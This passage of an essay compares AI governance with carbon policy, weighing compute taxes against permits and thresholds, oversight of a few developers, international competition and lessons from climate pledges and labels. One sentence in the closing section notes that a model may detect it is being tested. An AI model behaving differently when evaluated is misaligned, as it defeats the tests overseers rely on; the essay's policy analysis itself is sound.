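*Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) considers users who do different amounts of harm per unit. If the regulator knows only the average harm and wants to avoid the worst outcome, the best policy is a limit on how much each user consumes. A tax mainly discourages the users who gain least from the activity, and they may be the harmless ones. That happened with the two AI models, where the dangerous one was also more profitable. A uniform tax can be better if the regulator knows that the users who gain most do less harm per unit. In AI, the companies most eager for computing power are racing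 to build the most capable models, so they probably do more harm per unit.

### Other ways AI differs from carbon

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from, so companies can trade permits without changing the total harm. AI risks differ from one another in kind. If a developer whose model might help hackers sold its permits to one whose model might help terrorists make a virus, the danger would change even though the number of permits stayed the same. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis to this problem. It finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, even if the exchange rate between them reflects their expected benefits.

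The harm from emissions also adds up, whereas a single accident may do most of the harm from AI. A commenter on *Data Taxation*, an Effective Altruism Forum proposal for slowing AI progress, notes that 1,000 drivers cause 1,000 times the harm of one. But the first company to train a much more powerful model adds a large new risk, and companies that follow with similar models add less. A flat charge would be too low for the first company and too high for the others.

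Carbon policy also changes slowly enough for researchers to study it. When Colmer and colleagues published their analysis of French factories in 2024, their data ended in 2012, but the European carbon market they studied was still operating. By the time a similar study of AI appeared, developers would have replaced the models it covered many times. A threshold can become outdated even sooner. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in two years, well below the threshold in California's law. According to a 2025 article published by the Carnegie Endowment, risk also increasingly comes from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, which a training threshold does not measure.

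Competition from abroad is a problem for both policies. French manufacturers did not appear to move their emissions abroad, but a developer with data centres in several countries could move a training run much faster than a manufacturer could move a factory. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also notes that AI develops faster than the problems climate policy addresses and affects competition more immediately.

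The least careful developer may also account for much of the danger. Suppose nine developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster and a tenth, based abroad, has a 10% chance. If their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 18%. A law that cuts the risk from each of the first nine by 90% would lower that chance only to about 11%.

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, tries to solve this problem with an agreement between the United States and China. Countries would cap their production of robots and computing power and auction tradable permits. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that citizens would receive the revenue as a dividend, which makes the plan similar to a tax on capital that funds a basic income. The charge would be relatively hard to evade because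 companies would have to buy permits before building anything.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, reports that production could still grow fourfold each year and that a permit for one robot would cost around $200,000. The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to caps based on each country's existing number of robots. Climate negotiators have faced similar disputes over how to divide emissions cuts.

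### What makes AI easier to govern

Regulators have to track more than 12,000 plants in the European carbon market, but only a few companies can train the most capable AI models. These companies are in a handful of countries, and according to *Compute Governance Literature Review*, few cloud providers have enough chips to serve them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons computing power is attractive to regulators: they can detect it, deny access to it and measure it, and a few companies control the supply of chips.

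The scale of the equipment makes it hard to hide. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI would need at least 120,000 advanced chips, costing $3.6 billion, just to answer its users' questions as fast as they arrive. Christoph cites a forecast that data centres worldwide could use more than 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about as much as Japan.

Because there are so few AI developers, a government has less need for a price. A carbon price is useful largely because no regulator can learn what cutting emissions would cost each of thousands of factories. A regulator with 200 inspectors could put 20 inside each of ten AI developers. It would still have to find people able to judge the safeguards, but it would not need a market to discover which developers could improve most cheaply.

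A permit market might also work badly with so few buyers, because a rich developer could buy extra permits to keep them from a rival. Having so few developers would, however, help a regulator that used computing power only to decide whom to inspect. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends this use, describing training compute as an imperfect proxy for risk but the best first filter available. A mistake in the filter would cause an unnecessary or missed inspection, while a mistake in a price would affect every decision a developer made about computing power.

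### Which lessons carry over

A comparison can be useful even when two cases differ in important ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that comparisons can warn policymakers about what won't work for AI and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The evidence on climate pledges is useful mainly as a warning, because it concerns how companies respond to praise, blame and cost. AI developers have the same reasons to take credit for promises they haven't yet kept.

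*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the poor record of voluntary climate commitments to question whether such commitments are adequate for AI. The problem could be worse for AI because some commitments are harder to verify. Researchers could often use emissions data to check climate targets that companies had stopped reporting on, but they have no such way to check a promise to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. However, the leading AI developers are under much closer scrutiny. The media rarely covered missed climate targets, whereas researchers and journalists quickly noticed when Anthropic removed its pause commitment.

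The main lesson from labels, that companies improve whatever the test measures, applies even more to AI because a model may detect that it is being tested. The success of crash-test ratings is less relevant because car buyers were protecting themselves. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) makes a more hopeful case for market pressure. It argues that uncertainty about risk discourages businesses from adopting AI, so audits, insurance and careful purchasing could make AI safer and help it spread. This argument is plausible mainly for failures that hurt the customer.

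Lessons from greenwashing enforcement carry over most directly to AI, because many of the same consumer laws apply. The risk that companies respond to enforcement by saying less also carries over.

The estimated effects of carbon prices do not carry over to AI. A finding that a charge of $20 a tonne cuts emissions by 7% cannot be used to estimate how far a charge on computing would reduce the chance of a disaster. But the French factories cut emissions in anticipation of later carbon prices. An AI safety law with a firm future date could similarly affect the data centres and security systems that developers are building now, if they believe the law will still exist by then.
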